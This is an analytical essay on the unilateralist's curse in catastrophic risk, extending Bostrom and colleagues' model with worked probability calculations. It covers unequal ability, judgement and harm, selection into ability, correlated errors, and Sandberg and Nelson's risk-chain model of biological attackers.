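# How Unequal Capability Affects the Unilateralist's Curse in Catastrophic Risk

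## The unilateralist's curse and what it assumes about who can act

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take a harmful step too often when any one of its well-meaning, fallible members can take that step alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) give an example in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*: suppose each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation weighs the costs and benefits separately. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the costs and goes ahead, and the earth's average temperature drops by almost one degree.

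The nation that acts only has to be the most optimistic of the twenty. It need not be more careless than the rest, and nobody in the story is greedy or hostile. As the number of nations grows, the most optimistic one is more likely to have made a serious mistake. This is why writers on catastrophic risk mention the curse when discussing pathogen research, nuclear secrets and climate engineering.

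The story also simplifies by assuming that all twenty nations can act. With most dangerous technologies, a few actors could go ahead soon, some others could do so after years of expensive work, and nearly everyone else could not at all. People who think about the curse disagree about how this inequality affects it, and their disagreement starts from the original model.

### How the model works

An initiative has a true value V*, which is its net contribution to the common good. Nobody knows V*, which may be positive or negative. Each of N actors forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error. The errors are independent and come from the same distribution, where F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x. An actor goes ahead if and only if its estimate is above zero.

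Now let V* be negative, so that everyone ought to hold back. An actor gets this wrong when its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, that is, when the error exceeds −V*. The chance of that is p = 1 − F(−V*), the misjudgement probability. The chance that one actor rightly holds back is therefore F(−V*), and because the errors are independent, the chance that all N hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. What remains is the chance that at least one actor wrongly goes ahead:

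P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues assume normally distributed errors (mean zero, standard deviation 1) and a harm of V* = −1, so a typical error is about as large as the harm. A single actor then has a 15.9% chance of misjudging the action as beneficial. The chance that at least one actor misjudges it rises to 49.9% with four actors and 57.8% with five. They write that four actors are enough to pass 50%, which is slightly too high. They do not calculate the chance for the twenty nations in their own story, but the formula gives 96.8%.

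This happens even if nobody is biased. Each actor is as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful, but one yes is enough to launch the initiative. If the initiative is good, with V* = +1, the group misses it only when all five actors are gloomy enough to say no, and the chance of that is about one in ten thousand. The same five actors will launch a bad initiative more often than not. Bostrom and colleagues call this the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result that the average judgement of a large group tends towards the truth when its members are individually better than a coin toss. Here the highest judgement decides instead of the average, and it tends to rise further above the truth as the group grows.

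P approaches certainty as the number of actors grows, but an endnote to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives an exception. If errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it, no actor can misjudge the step badly enough to take it, and P stays at zero however many actors there are. This exception deserves more attention than an endnote when the subject is catastrophe. Even without a strict limit, greater harm makes error much less likely. Changing V* from −1 to −3 in the formula lowers each actor's probability of misjudgement to about 0.13%. The chance that at least one of twenty actors goes wrong is then only 2.7%, and it takes more than 500 actors to raise that chance to one half. A small group of capable actors is therefore dangerous mainly where the harm is hard to tell from a benefit. For a plainly ruinous step, well-meaning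 error becomes a serious worry only when a great many actors can take it, or when their judgement is much worse than the normal curve allows.

### The winner's curse

The unilateralist's curse is closely related to the winner's curse in auction theory. Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988) explains the latter with oil companies bidding for the drilling rights to one piece of land. The rights are worth the same to every company, but nobody knows how much, so each relies on its experts' estimates. Even if the estimates are right on average, the winner is likely to be the company with the highest one, and it tends to pay more than the oil is worth or at least to earn less than it expected.

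The effect shows up even with very small stakes. Thaler reports 48 auctions in which business students bid for jars of coins and other objects, each jar worth $8. The students underestimated the value on average, guessing $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. In another set of experiments, groups of three to five bidders usually made a profit, while groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction, partly because people bid more aggressively when they had more rivals. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, by contrast, an actor behaves the same way however many others there are.

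The winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse differ in who bears the loss. A company that overbids at an auction loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to learn from the mistake. An actor who wrongly goes ahead with an initiative imposes the loss on everyone, including those who judged correctly, and if the step is irreversible, there may be no later chance to do better.

### What the model takes for granted

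Four assumptions matter once actors differ in what they can do: every actor counted can carry out the initiative, its effect is the same whoever carries it out, the actors' errors are independent, and all the actors aim at the common good.

Independence is the easiest assumption to test on paper. If five actors rely on the same faulty data and all make the same mistake, they are in effect one actor, and the chance of wrongful action is 15.9% rather than the 57.8% for five independent actors. Real cases fall between these two extremes. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues concede that actual actors are likely to have overlapping information and different starting beliefs, and to be unsure how many others there are. They add that a model could include all this but would be far more complex.

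The formula also assumes that each actor simply follows its own estimate. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested something close to this assumption in eight experiments, with participants including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. People with a shared goal imposed risky events too often, as the curse predicts. But when only a few people could impose the event, and knew that the stakes were high, reluctance to carry sole responsibility for a bad outcome reduced the excess. If that holds outside the laboratory, the number of capable actors affects p as well as N, and a small group is safer than the formula suggests.

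The assumption about who can act is harder to see because it is part of the definition of N. Bostrom and colleagues write that the problem gets worse with more agents "capable of undertaking the initiative", and they use almost the same words when they propose that such agents hold a vote. Let an actor's ability, a, be the probability that it can carry out the initiative once it has decided to. The original model gives every actor counted in N an ability of 1 and every other actor an ability of 0, so it cannot represent a laboratory with a one-in-ten chance of success.

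Much therefore depends on who is counted as able to act. The aerosol example counts only the twenty most advanced nations. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) suggests that most cities could afford such a project, in which case somebody is almost certain to start one. The two versions differ only in the threshold for being an actor, not in the science or in anyone's judgement.

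When Bostrom and colleagues discuss who should vote on an initiative, they notice that some agents may lack the means to undertake it only because they once judged it a bad idea and so stopped developing the capacity. A vote among capable agents would then lean towards enthusiasts. Their paper treats this as a problem for the fairness and accuracy of the vote and leaves the probability formula unchanged, but it affects the formula just as much. If those who favour a step are the ones who acquire the means to take it, which we can call selection into ability, then the capable actors are not a random sample of everyone with an opinion. They already tend to overestimate the step's value, so a risk estimate based only on how many there are will be too low.

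### Four meanings of "capability"

Much of the confusion on this subject arises because "capability" has several meanings. In the sense closest to the model, it is the means to act. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that these means vary widely by technology. Even with perfect knowledge, only large, state-like actors could build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a banking program. In biology the limits include money, time, equipment and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing the work. Information that is hazardous in the hands of a rogue state can be harmless in those of a would-be bioterrorist.

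Capability can also mean good judgement, which in the model is a low p. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigners for the welfare of AI systems, considers ten organisations that each judge a tricky case correctly 90% of the time. The chance that all ten get it right is about 35%. If careful checking cuts each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3%, that chance rises to about 74%. Whether actors with more means to act also have better judgement is an open empirical question. A rich state may have better advisers than a lone enthusiast, in which case the actors most able to do harm are the least likely to do it by mistake. Selection into ability has the opposite effect, making the actors who gain the means to do harm more likely to do it by mistake.

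The original model also gives the initiative a single value, V*, no matter who carries it out. According to the essay on digital minds, this is probably unrealistic, because an actor who judges badly will probably execute badly as well. The effect also depends on the actor's size. Armstrong observes that a large technology company can release a product to a vast number of people at once, and that governments may then find it hard to regulate away, while they can more easily rein in a small company after the fact. Modeling such actors would require a separate V* for each. A weak actor might be quite likely to succeed at something minor and have almost no chance of doing something terrible.

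The remaining sense is the power to stop others. Bostrom and colleagues define a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative whatever the others want. "Spoil" covers cases such as the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. There the curse runs in reverse, and members block too many good initiatives. But all five hold the same veto, and the definition leaves out cases where a strong actor can stop a weak one and the weak one can do nothing in return. Armstrong thinks this is close to how the world works. He finds it very unlikely that a single city would start a project of global consequence over everyone else's objections, however cheap the aerosols, because states negotiate such matters until the powerful ones accept a result and overrule the few weaker objectors. His evidence is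 general experience with pollution agreements, which he admits are more a matter of coordination than of unilateral action, so his claim is plausible but unproven.

### Error, malice and racing

The unilateralist's curse is a theory of honest mistakes, and malice is one of two other kinds of dangerous behaviour that look like it from outside. A terrorist who releases a pathogen has not overestimated the benefit to humanity, and asking his peers for a second opinion would not correct him. Many real risks combine honest mistakes with malice. As Lewis, Millett and their co-authors note, the people who produce hazardous biological information may be quite different from those who misuse it. A well-meaning scientist may publish a finding by mistake of judgement, and a malicious reader may then exploit it. The curse applies only to the scientist's decision. The two decisions also require different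 abilities, since plenty of people could publish a finding that they could never turn into a weapon, and vice versa.

Actors may also take catastrophic risks because they are racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can move faster by skimping on safety. A team in this model knows it is raising the risk of disaster, but accepts that risk because it dislikes the prospect of a rival's success. Enmity is the paper's term for the strength of that dislike. When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the model gives a risk of zero if enmity is zero. The unilateralist's curse, however, is at full strength without enmity, among actors who wish each other well and want the same thing. Misjudgment and rivalry are harder to separate in practice, since a government can overrate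 its own project and fear its rival at the same time.

There are five competing views of how unequal ability affects the curse. The most conservative keeps the curse and weights each actor by its ability, so many weak actors may together count for as much as a few strong ones. Another view is that a few highly capable actors carry most of the risk. *Who Should We Fear More* supports this view by modelling the steps leading to a biological release and finding that the likely perpetrator is highly powered, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. Some expect powerful states to hold weaker ones back, which would make technical means a poor guide to who can act. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* takes the view that careful actors correct for the curse. Bostrom and colleagues hope for a similar correction in proposing the principle of conformity, which calls for actors to lower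 their readiness to act alone. Others think rivalry, not misjudgement, makes weaker contenders go ahead, because a contender that has fallen behind may see cutting corners as its only chance of winning.

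## The view that the curse still holds, with each actor weighted by its ability

The simplest way to account for unequal ability is to keep the model of the unilateralist's curse but treat ability as a matter of degree. A laboratory with a one-in-ten chance of carrying out a harmful step still adds to the risk, though less than a laboratory that is sure to succeed. On this view, the only error in the story of the twenty nations is how it counts them. If each actor is weighted roughly by its ability, the curse still holds, and unequal ability changes only its size.

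The case for this view is mostly arithmetic. Bostrom and colleagues give no formula for actors of unequal ability, so the formula below extends theirs. The figures based on it are new calculations.

### The weighted formula

Give each actor i its own ability, a_i, and its own misjudgement probability, p_i. An actor does harm by mistake only if it wrongly judges the step beneficial and then succeeds in carrying it out. The chance of both is a_i × p_i, so the chance that this actor does no harm is 1 − a_i p_i. If the actors err and succeed independently of one another, the rest follows as in the original model, and the chance that at least one actor does harm is:

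P = 1 − ∏(1 − a_i p_i)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply over all the actors". When every ability is 1 and everyone judges equally well, this is the original formula. An actor with an ability of 0 contributes a factor of 1, so it makes no difference. For simplicity, the formula still treats ability as a single number, although it may reflect a whole chain of steps, as in *Who Should We Fear More*. It also assumes that each actor follows its own impression, which *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues a rational actor would not do.

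The table adds five hypothetical actors one at a time. Each has the 15.9% chance of misjudgement from the original example, and their abilities are 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

| Ability of the actor added | Its own chance of doing harm | Chance that anyone so far does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| 0.2 | 3.2% | 25.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 26.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.8% | 26.8% |

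With five fully able actors, the probability would be 57.8%. With the strongest actor alone, it is 15.9%. The four weaker actors add about 11 percentage points to that, whereas four fully able actors would add 42. Unequal ability therefore removes roughly three quarters of that increase.

Unequal ability cannot remove all of the curse. If actors err independently, each new one multiplies the chance that nobody does harm by 1 − ap, which is below 1 whenever the actor has some ability and some chance of error. Every such actor therefore raises P, however feeble it is. The increase is the actor's own chance of doing harm multiplied by the chance that nobody else has already done it. This is the best argument for the view, because the curse disappears only if all but one of the actors are completely unable to do harm or completely reliable, and few real groups of actors meet that condition.

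A convenient way to express the result is the effective number of actors, meaning how many fully able, equally fallible actors would give the same P. Solving the original formula for N gives:

effective number = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

For the five unequal actors, the effective number is 1.8, close to the sum of their abilities, 1.85. When everyone judges equally well, the effective number never exceeds this sum and gets closer to it as p gets smaller, so adding up abilities is a good rule of thumb. Weak actors can also matter if there are many of them. About 22 actors with an ability of 0.05 add as much risk as one fully able actor, and a hundred of them have an effective number of 4.6.

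The view that the curse still holds is too simple in one respect, because low ability can reverse the bias towards action. In the original model, five fully able actors almost never miss a good step. The five unequal actors miss a good step (V* = +1) 6.7% of the time, because some of those who favour it cannot carry it out. If all five had an ability of 0.05, they would take the bad step 3.9% of the time and miss the good one 80.7% of the time. Such a group does too little overall, so someone who thinks of the curse as a general bias towards action could fairly say that it has gone. This matters less for catastrophic risk, since a missed benefit is seldom as bad as a disaster that cannot be undone.

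### Whether inequality raises or lowers the risk

People who argue about whether unequal ability makes the world safer often have different comparisons in mind, and each comparison has its own answer.

Most people who hold this view imagine a world where every actor is able, then take ability away from the majority. This always lowers the risk. It matters surprisingly little which actor loses a given amount of ability. In the five-actor example, cutting the strongest actor's ability from 1 to 0.9 lowers the risk by 1.4 percentage points, and removing the actor with an ability of 0.1 lowers it by 1.2. A regulator could reasonably pursue whichever reduction is cheaper.

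The reverse also holds, often because of shared information. Lewis and colleagues, writing on biotechnology, argue that if the expected misusers are few and highly sophisticated, sharing easily discovered information does little damage, since they probably know it or soon will. If the expected misusers are numerous and unsophisticated, publicising even easily rediscovered information can be risky. Their argument concerns malice, but the same arithmetic applies to honest error. Publication may raise many low abilities, but it hardly changes one that is already close to 1. Doubling the ability of a hundred weak actors from 0.05 to 0.1 raises P from 54.9% to 79.8%.

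Another comparison holds total ability fixed and changes only how the actors share it. The five unequal actors have a total of 1.85. If each had 0.37 instead, P would be 26.1%, slightly below the 26.8% for the unequal group. Concentrating the ability as far as possible, with one actor at 1, another at 0.85 and the rest at 0, gives 27.2%. Inequality raises the risk in this comparison because positive numbers with a given sum have the largest product when they are all equal (the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means). The chance that nobody does harm is such a product, so it is largest when the actors have equal ability.

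Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, proved a much more general result. He considered independent trials with a fixed expected number of successes, and asked which chances of success make the expected value of a function of the number of successes largest or smallest. For a strictly convex function, one whose graph bends upwards at every point, the expected value is highest when all the chances are equal. The probability that nobody acts is the expected value of a function that is 1 at zero successes and 0 everywhere else. This function bends upwards at only one point, so it is convex but not strictly convex. Equal chances still give the highest value, and by the argument from arithmetic and geometric means, no other set of chances matches it.

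The explanation is overlap. Both groups produce the same expected number of wrongful acts, about 0.29, but in the equal group more of those acts occur when two or more actors go ahead, even though the step needs only one. The chance that two or more go ahead is 3.1% in the equal group and 2.5% in the unequal one, in line with another of Hoeffding's theorems.

The conclusion reverses for steps that need a partner. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes a generalised curse in which no advocate can start an AI rights movement alone but any two can. If the total ability is fixed, dividing it unequally makes such a step slightly less likely.

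Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, survey later work on unequal trials, including a result that closely parallels the effective number. It gives the probability of acting that each member of an equal group would need for the chance that no one acts to match that of the unequal group. For the five unequal actors this is 6.0%, compared with their average of 5.9%. The difference is usually this small, and the distribution of ability matters much only when misjudgement is common. If p were 50%, P would be 64.0% for the equal group and 68.7% for the unequal group.

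Now suppose that chance sets each actor's ability independently, with no fixed total to share out. Each of the five has a 37% chance of being fully able and is otherwise completely unable. P is 26.1%, the same as if all five had an ability of 0.37. *Sharp multiple testing boundary for sparse sequences* (2021), a statistics paper on an unrelated problem, contains a short general proof that if the success probabilities are themselves independent random quantities, the trials remain independent and only the average probabilities matter. An analyst who knows the average ability therefore does not need to know which actors are able, provided that one actor's ability carries no information about another's, or about anyone's judgement.

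The proviso often fails because actors face a common barrier, a technical obstacle that stops all of them or none. Suppose such a barrier stops all five actors half the time. The rest of the time all five are able, and each has a 31.7% chance of misjudging the step. Each actor's overall chance of doing harm is still 15.9%, but P is now half of 1 − 0.683^5, or 42.6%. If each actor faced a separate obstacle with the same odds, P would be 57.8%.

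The gap widens as the number of actors grows. Twenty actors behind a common barrier have a P of 50.0%, which more actors cannot raise, whereas twenty with separate obstacles have a P of 96.8%. A common barrier offers only limited reassurance, however, because the figure of 42.6% for five actors averages over one situation in which the barrier holds and there is no risk, and another in which it has fallen and P is 85.2%. Technical barriers also tend to disappear permanently once somebody overcomes them, so how long a barrier will last matters as well as how likely it is to hold today.

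The last three comparisons can all involve the same average ability, but they differ in how the actors' abilities vary together. P rises slightly when one actor's gain is another's loss, stays the same when abilities vary independently, and falls, sometimes by a lot, when they rise and fall together. A single measure of how unequal the actors are would not capture these differences.

### Unequal judgement

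So far everyone has judged equally well. Letting judgement vary can matter a good deal more than letting ability vary.

Consider a step with V* = −1, and suppose that errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for careful actors and 2 for careless ones. The step looks beneficial to any actor that overestimates its value by more than 1. For a careful actor, that is an error of more than two standard deviations, which happens 2.3% of the time. For a careless actor, it is an error of more than half a standard deviation, which happens 30.9% of the time. One careless actor therefore adds as much risk as 16 careful ones.

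The contrast becomes extreme when the harm is larger. At V* = −3, the careless actor still errs 6.7% of the time, while the careful one errs about once in a billion times. It would take about 70 million careful actors to match the careless one's chance of error. The direction of this difference is more trustworthy than its size, which depends on the far tail of the normal curve, and even careful people are occasionally wrong in ways that no such curve predicts. The result that well-meaning actors seldom misjudge a plainly ruinous step holds only for actors whose errors are small compared with the harm.

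Weighting by ability alone is therefore not enough, because an actor's contribution is the product of a and p. At V* = −1, a careless actor with an ability of 0.1 has a 3.1% chance of doing harm, compared with 2.3% for a careful actor that is certain to succeed if it acts. Where the risk lies can also depend on which actors judge badly. With abilities of 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, P is 26.0% if the strongest actor is careful and the rest are careless, and the four weaker actors alone would give 24.3%. If the strongest is careless and the rest are careful, P is 32.2%, and the four weaker actors alone would give only 1.9%. A government would need a different policy in each case, even though the totals are fairly close.

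Bias has much the same effect as carelessness. An actor with the ordinary error spread of 1 that overestimates the value of the step by 0.5 on average will misjudge it 30.9% of the time, as often as an unbiased actor with twice the spread. Bostrom and colleagues, in a note to their 2013 version, treat optimism bias as a separate problem from the curse, since a biased actor can go wrong even when it is the only one. They add that pessimism bias does not remove the curse. As long as large enough errors remain possible, the chance that someone goes ahead still grows with the number of actors, although pessimism and the curse may partly cancel each other out.

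Actors may also differ in their appetite for risk. According to *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, less risk-averse actors are likely to take unilateral steps more often. Even if two actors make identical estimates, the less risk-averse one would then have a higher p in the formula.

A group that votes is much less exposed to its worst members. Another note in the 2013 version by Bostrom and colleagues says that a majority vote can do well even with some poor judges, as long as the voters' average competence is above 50%. In a unilateralist situation, the good judges cannot outvote the bad one, and their restraint keeps only their own contributions to P small.

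### Unequal harm

P measures the chance that something bad happens, which summarizes the risk well only if the harm is about the same whoever causes it, as the original model assumes. If each actor i would do a different amount of harm, h_i, and the harms add up, the expected loss is the sum of a_i × p_i × h_i, which can change in the opposite direction from P.

Suppose twenty small actors could each do 1 unit of harm, with an ability of 0.2 and a misjudgement probability of 15.9%. One large actor is fully able and could do 100 units. Its typical errors are half the size of the harm it would do, so its misjudgement probability is lower, at 2.3%. The chance that anyone does harm is 48.7%. Removing the small actors would cut that chance to 2.3%, but the large actor accounts for 78% of the expected loss. Which actors matter most therefore depends on whether the aim is to reduce how often harm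 occurs or how much damage is expected.

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* predicts that actors who judge badly also execute badly. If so, poor judgement and large harm may also go together, which would raise the expected loss. Suppose two fully able actors have misjudgement probabilities of 30% and 10%. If the worse judge would do 3 units of harm and the better judge 1, the expected loss is 1.0. If each would do 2 units, it is 0.8. The average harm and the average error rate are the same in both cases, but the loss is a quarter larger when the worse judge would also do more harm.

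The essay is about political campaigns, where a clumsy launch can turn the public against a cause for years. Its argument applies less well to actions that are hard to carry out at all. An organisation that makes many mistakes in a demanding technical project may fail, in which case poor execution lowers a instead of raising h. Which effect is larger depends on whether a half-finished or botched attempt is itself dangerous. For example, a botched attempt to cool the planet might be worse than a competent one, but a botched attempt to build a complicated device will often produce nothing.

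P is still the right measure for a catastrophe that would be equally total whoever set it off, but assessing most other harms also requires the expected loss.

### Selection into ability

The weighted formula takes abilities as given, so it leaves out what determines which actors become able. This can badly mislead someone who starts from a list of able actors.

Suppose twenty actors could each build the means to take a harmful step, with V* = −1, and each builds only if it judges the step beneficial. Each has a 15.9% chance of making that mistake, so about three will build on average. If exactly three do, they are able to act because they have already misjudged the step. If they learn nothing new before the final decision, all three will still favour the step, and the true risk is close to 100%. An analyst who arrives later and gives each of these three the usual 15.9% chance of misjudgement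 would underestimate the risk, putting it at 40.4%.

The size of the analyst's error depends on how much the later judgement repeats the earlier one. The table compares three cases. In the middle case, an actor's errors at the two stages have a correlation of 0.5.

| Judgement after building | Chance that a builder misjudges again | Risk from three builders | Risk from all twenty, before anyone builds |
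|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely fresh | 15.9% | 40.4% | 39.9% |
| Half correlated with the first | 39.4% | 77.7% | 72.5% |
| No new evidence | 100% | 100% | 96.8% |

The bottom right figure is the risk that the original model gives for twenty fully able nations. Selection has not raised the risk above that level, but it has moved the curse to an earlier date, when the actors were deciding whether to build, and left a short list of able actors that looks reassuring. The count should therefore include everyone who could have acquired the means, even those who considered it and declined. Those who declined are hard to count because deciding not to build something leaves few traces.

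The top row shows that judging the step afresh after building is a safeguard. It lowers the risk, as assessed before anyone builds, from 96.8% to 39.9%, because an actor then has to make two separate mistakes. Long, expensive projects give people many chances to reconsider, but they also give them careers, budgets and reputations to defend, which would make the later judgement less independent of the first. The example cannot show which effect is stronger.

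*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes something like selection into ability among AI companies. It explains the companies' behaviour partly by the fact that their leaders are people who convinced themselves that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would be all right. Some people already expected in 2015 that making such a system safe would be very hard, and according to the supplement, none of them founded OpenAI. It adds that, more generally, the head of a bold new company is likely to overestimate the chance of success, because people who overestimate it are more likely to try.

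This testimony comes from committed opponents of the companies and is based partly on their own conversations with the leaders. There is no systematic comparison with people who declined to start a company. Some of the quotations they collect also suggest that the leaders had noticed the danger. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk said that he had dragged his feet on AI until he concluded that it would happen with or without him. Selection may have favoured people who were optimistic about their own ability to manage the danger, or people who thought abstaining was pointless, and only the first is the kind of misjudgement the curse describes.

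Selection is also weaker when people acquire an ability for some other reason. A state may build a weapon to deter its enemies while believing that using it would be a disaster, and a biologist may learn a technique to make vaccines. In such cases, having the means is weak evidence of an actor's opinion of the harmful step. The same is true when the means become cheap enough to be widely available. Selection is probably strongest where the ability is expensive, has few other uses, and takes years of commitment to acquire.

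Those who build may also know more than those who abstain. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues raise this as a difficulty with giving a vote to people who cannot undertake an initiative. Such people may lack information that bears on its value, and sharing that information with them may be impossible or unwise. A builder's optimism could then partly reflect better evidence. To tell whether it does, one would have to compare what builders and abstainers thought before either group had invested anything.

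### The objection that real actors are not independent

Like the original model, the weighted formula assumes that actors make mistakes independently, although real actors read the same papers and consult the same experts. Armstrong adds that international negotiations inevitably involve sharing information and estimates of the benefits. If one actor's mistake makes others more likely to make the same mistake, the formula will usually overstate the risk.

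The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on how ability is distributed. However the actors' mistakes and successes are related, P is at least the largest single a × p and at most the sum of all of them. For five fully able actors, that range is 15.9% to 79.3%. For the five unequal actors, it is 15.9% to 29.4%, because the strongest actor accounts for so much of the risk that the relations among the others can change P only modestly.

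An intermediate case, in which every pair of actors has a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, supports this. Each actor still succeeds or fails separately. P for the five fully able actors drops from 57.8% to 41.4%, about the same as for three independent ones. For the five unequal actors, it drops only from 26.8% to 23.5%. Assuming independence is unrealistic in both cases, but it causes a much smaller error in P when the actors are unequal.

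The reason the errors are correlated also matters. If five fully able actors all rely on one faulty data set, they count as one actor, but their judgement is no better. If they pool five independent estimates and act on the average, the standard deviation of the error shrinks from 1 to 0.45 and P falls to 1.3%. Critics who point to shared information sometimes describe the first situation when they mean the second. Negotiation of the sort Armstrong describes could produce either, depending on whether the parties contribute separate evidence or repeat what they have all heard from the same source.

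There are reasons to expect actors to judge catastrophic risks fairly independently. Armstrong notes that rare, extreme disasters leave little data, so estimates depend heavily on the choice of model and actors reach very different views, which makes the curse stronger. However, actors could all choose the same bad model. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that the curse does not require perfect independence, and that coordination becomes harder as a field grows.

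The objection is strongest against the claim that a crowd of weak actors can be as dangerous as a few strong ones. If a hundred actors each have an ability of 0.05 and err independently, P is 54.9%, compared with 15.9% for a single fully able actor. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, P falls to 39.5%. If they all make the same error but succeed or fail separately, it is 15.8%, about the same as for one fully able actor. If they also share a common barrier, so that all hundred succeed or none does, P is 0.8%, the same as for one of them alone. The crowd's danger comes almost entirely from its members failing in different ways and at different times, which a headcount doesn't measure.

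## The view that a few highly capable actors carry most of the risk

A hundred actors with an ability of 0.05 can be dangerous together, but people who think strong actors carry most of the risk would argue that weak actors' ability is far below 0.05. A catastrophic act usually takes a series of steps, and an actor who fails at any of them fails altogether. A modest disadvantage at each step therefore compounds into an enormous one, so even a very large crowd of weak actors may add little to the risk from a handful of strong ones.

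In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the original paper on the curse, and biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson built a model to compare the biological risk from the many people with few resources with the risk from the few with great power. Their model concerns deliberate attacks, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to honest mistakes.

### The risk chain

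In the model, an actor starts with an intention and must pass N steps before a biological event occurs. Each actor's power is a single number, x. The chance of passing a step, s(x), is an S-shaped function of power. It is close to zero for the weakest actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near 1 for the strongest. Power follows a power law, so the number of actors with power x is proportional to x^(−α), where α is a constant. Most actors are therefore weak, but very strong ones are more common than they would be under a normal curve.

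Because the steps are independent, an actor's chance of passing all of them is s(x) multiplied by itself N times. The number of successes to expect from actors with power x is then proportional to:

x^(−α) × s(x)^N

The first factor shrinks as power grows, because strong actors are rare. The second grows with power, and grows faster when there are more steps. With many steps, the second factor outweighs the first over most of the range, so if an event occurs, the likely perpetrator is highly powered even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators. Sandberg and Nelson also find that when the steps are unequally difficult, the hardest step limits actors the most.

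To illustrate the turning point, suppose an actor with power x passes each step with probability s(x) = x^k / (c^k + x^k), where c is the power that gives an even chance of passing and k sets how steeply the chance rises. This curve and the numbers that follow are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Setting the slope of the product above to zero shows that the most common kind of perpetrator passes each step with probability 1 − α/(kN). If α and k are both 2, that is 87.5% for a chain of eight steps and 50% for a chain of two. If even the weakest actors do better than this, they become the most common perpetrators. This can happen because the chain gets shorter, which lowers the probability they need to exceed, or because the steps get easier, which raises their chance of passing each one.

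All of this concerns who would be responsible if an event occurred. The event could still be very unlikely, and weak actors add to its probability, as in the weighted formula.

### One strong actor against a thousand weak ones

A simpler example, also new, has only two kinds of actor. One strong actor has a 0.9 probability of passing each step, a thousand weak actors each have a 0.3 probability, and all of them try.

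| Number of steps | Chance that the strong actor succeeds | Chance that at least one weak actor succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 6% |
| 7 | 48% | 20% |
| 6 | 53% | 52% |
| 5 | 59% | 91% |
| 3 | 73% | almost 100% |

The strong actor is only three times as likely as a weak actor to complete each step, but it is 6,561 times as likely to complete all eight. Removing steps helps everyone, but it helps the weak actors much more. Cutting the steps from eight to five raises the strong actor's chance of success by about a third, while the chance that at least one of the weak actors succeeds rises from 6% to 91%.

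The two sides produce the same expected number of successes when the number of steps equals ln(M) / ln(r), where M is the number of weak actors for each strong one and r is the strong actor's advantage at each step. With M = 1000 and r = 3, that is about 6.3 steps. Because the formula uses the logarithm of M, only about two extra steps are needed to offset ten times as many weak actors.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a common argument for worrying about weak actors. In an interview quoted in the sceptical blog series *Exaggerating the risks*, he says that as biotechnology becomes widely available, the pool of people who might include someone with a motive to kill everyone grows thousands or millions of times larger. In the example, a pool a thousand times larger offsets the weak actors' disadvantage over about six steps. This large effect assumes that the newcomers are as capable as the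 weak actors already in the pool. If the technology spreads to people who have only a 10% chance of passing each step, the chance that any of a million of them completes eight steps is about 1%.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that the weak actors are equally skilled. Suppose the thousand weak actors still pass each step 30% of the time on average, but a hundred of them pass 60% of the time and the other nine hundred about 27%. The chance that at least one succeeds at all eight steps is then 82% instead of 6%, and nearly all of it comes from the better hundred. An analyst who knows only the average skill of a large population could badly underestimate the danger. Sandberg and Nelson's power law avoids this mistake by spreading actors over the whole range of power. It also blurs the line between the two camps, because the most dangerous members of a mostly weak crowd are fairly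 capable themselves.

Power may not be a single number either. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper about the misuse of AI systems, splits an actor's capacity into technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. When every step in a chain must succeed, an actor with uneven abilities is less likely to complete it than one with the same average ability at every step. Someone who passes each of six steps 60% of the time succeeds overall 4.7% of the time, while someone who passes three of them 90% of the time and the other three 30% of the time succeeds only 2.0% of the time. If two such uneven people have opposite strengths and each takes the steps they are good at, the pair succeeds 53% of the time. This is a reason to take organised groups more seriously than the same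 number of people working alone, and counting individuals would not show this difference.

### When some steps are much harder than others

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) uses a six-step version of the chain and rates the chance of success at each step, though it calls these ratings notional. It rates the chance as high for each of the first three steps, which run from forming the intention to having a plan and the relevant data. Of the three physical steps that follow, it rates two as low and one as medium.

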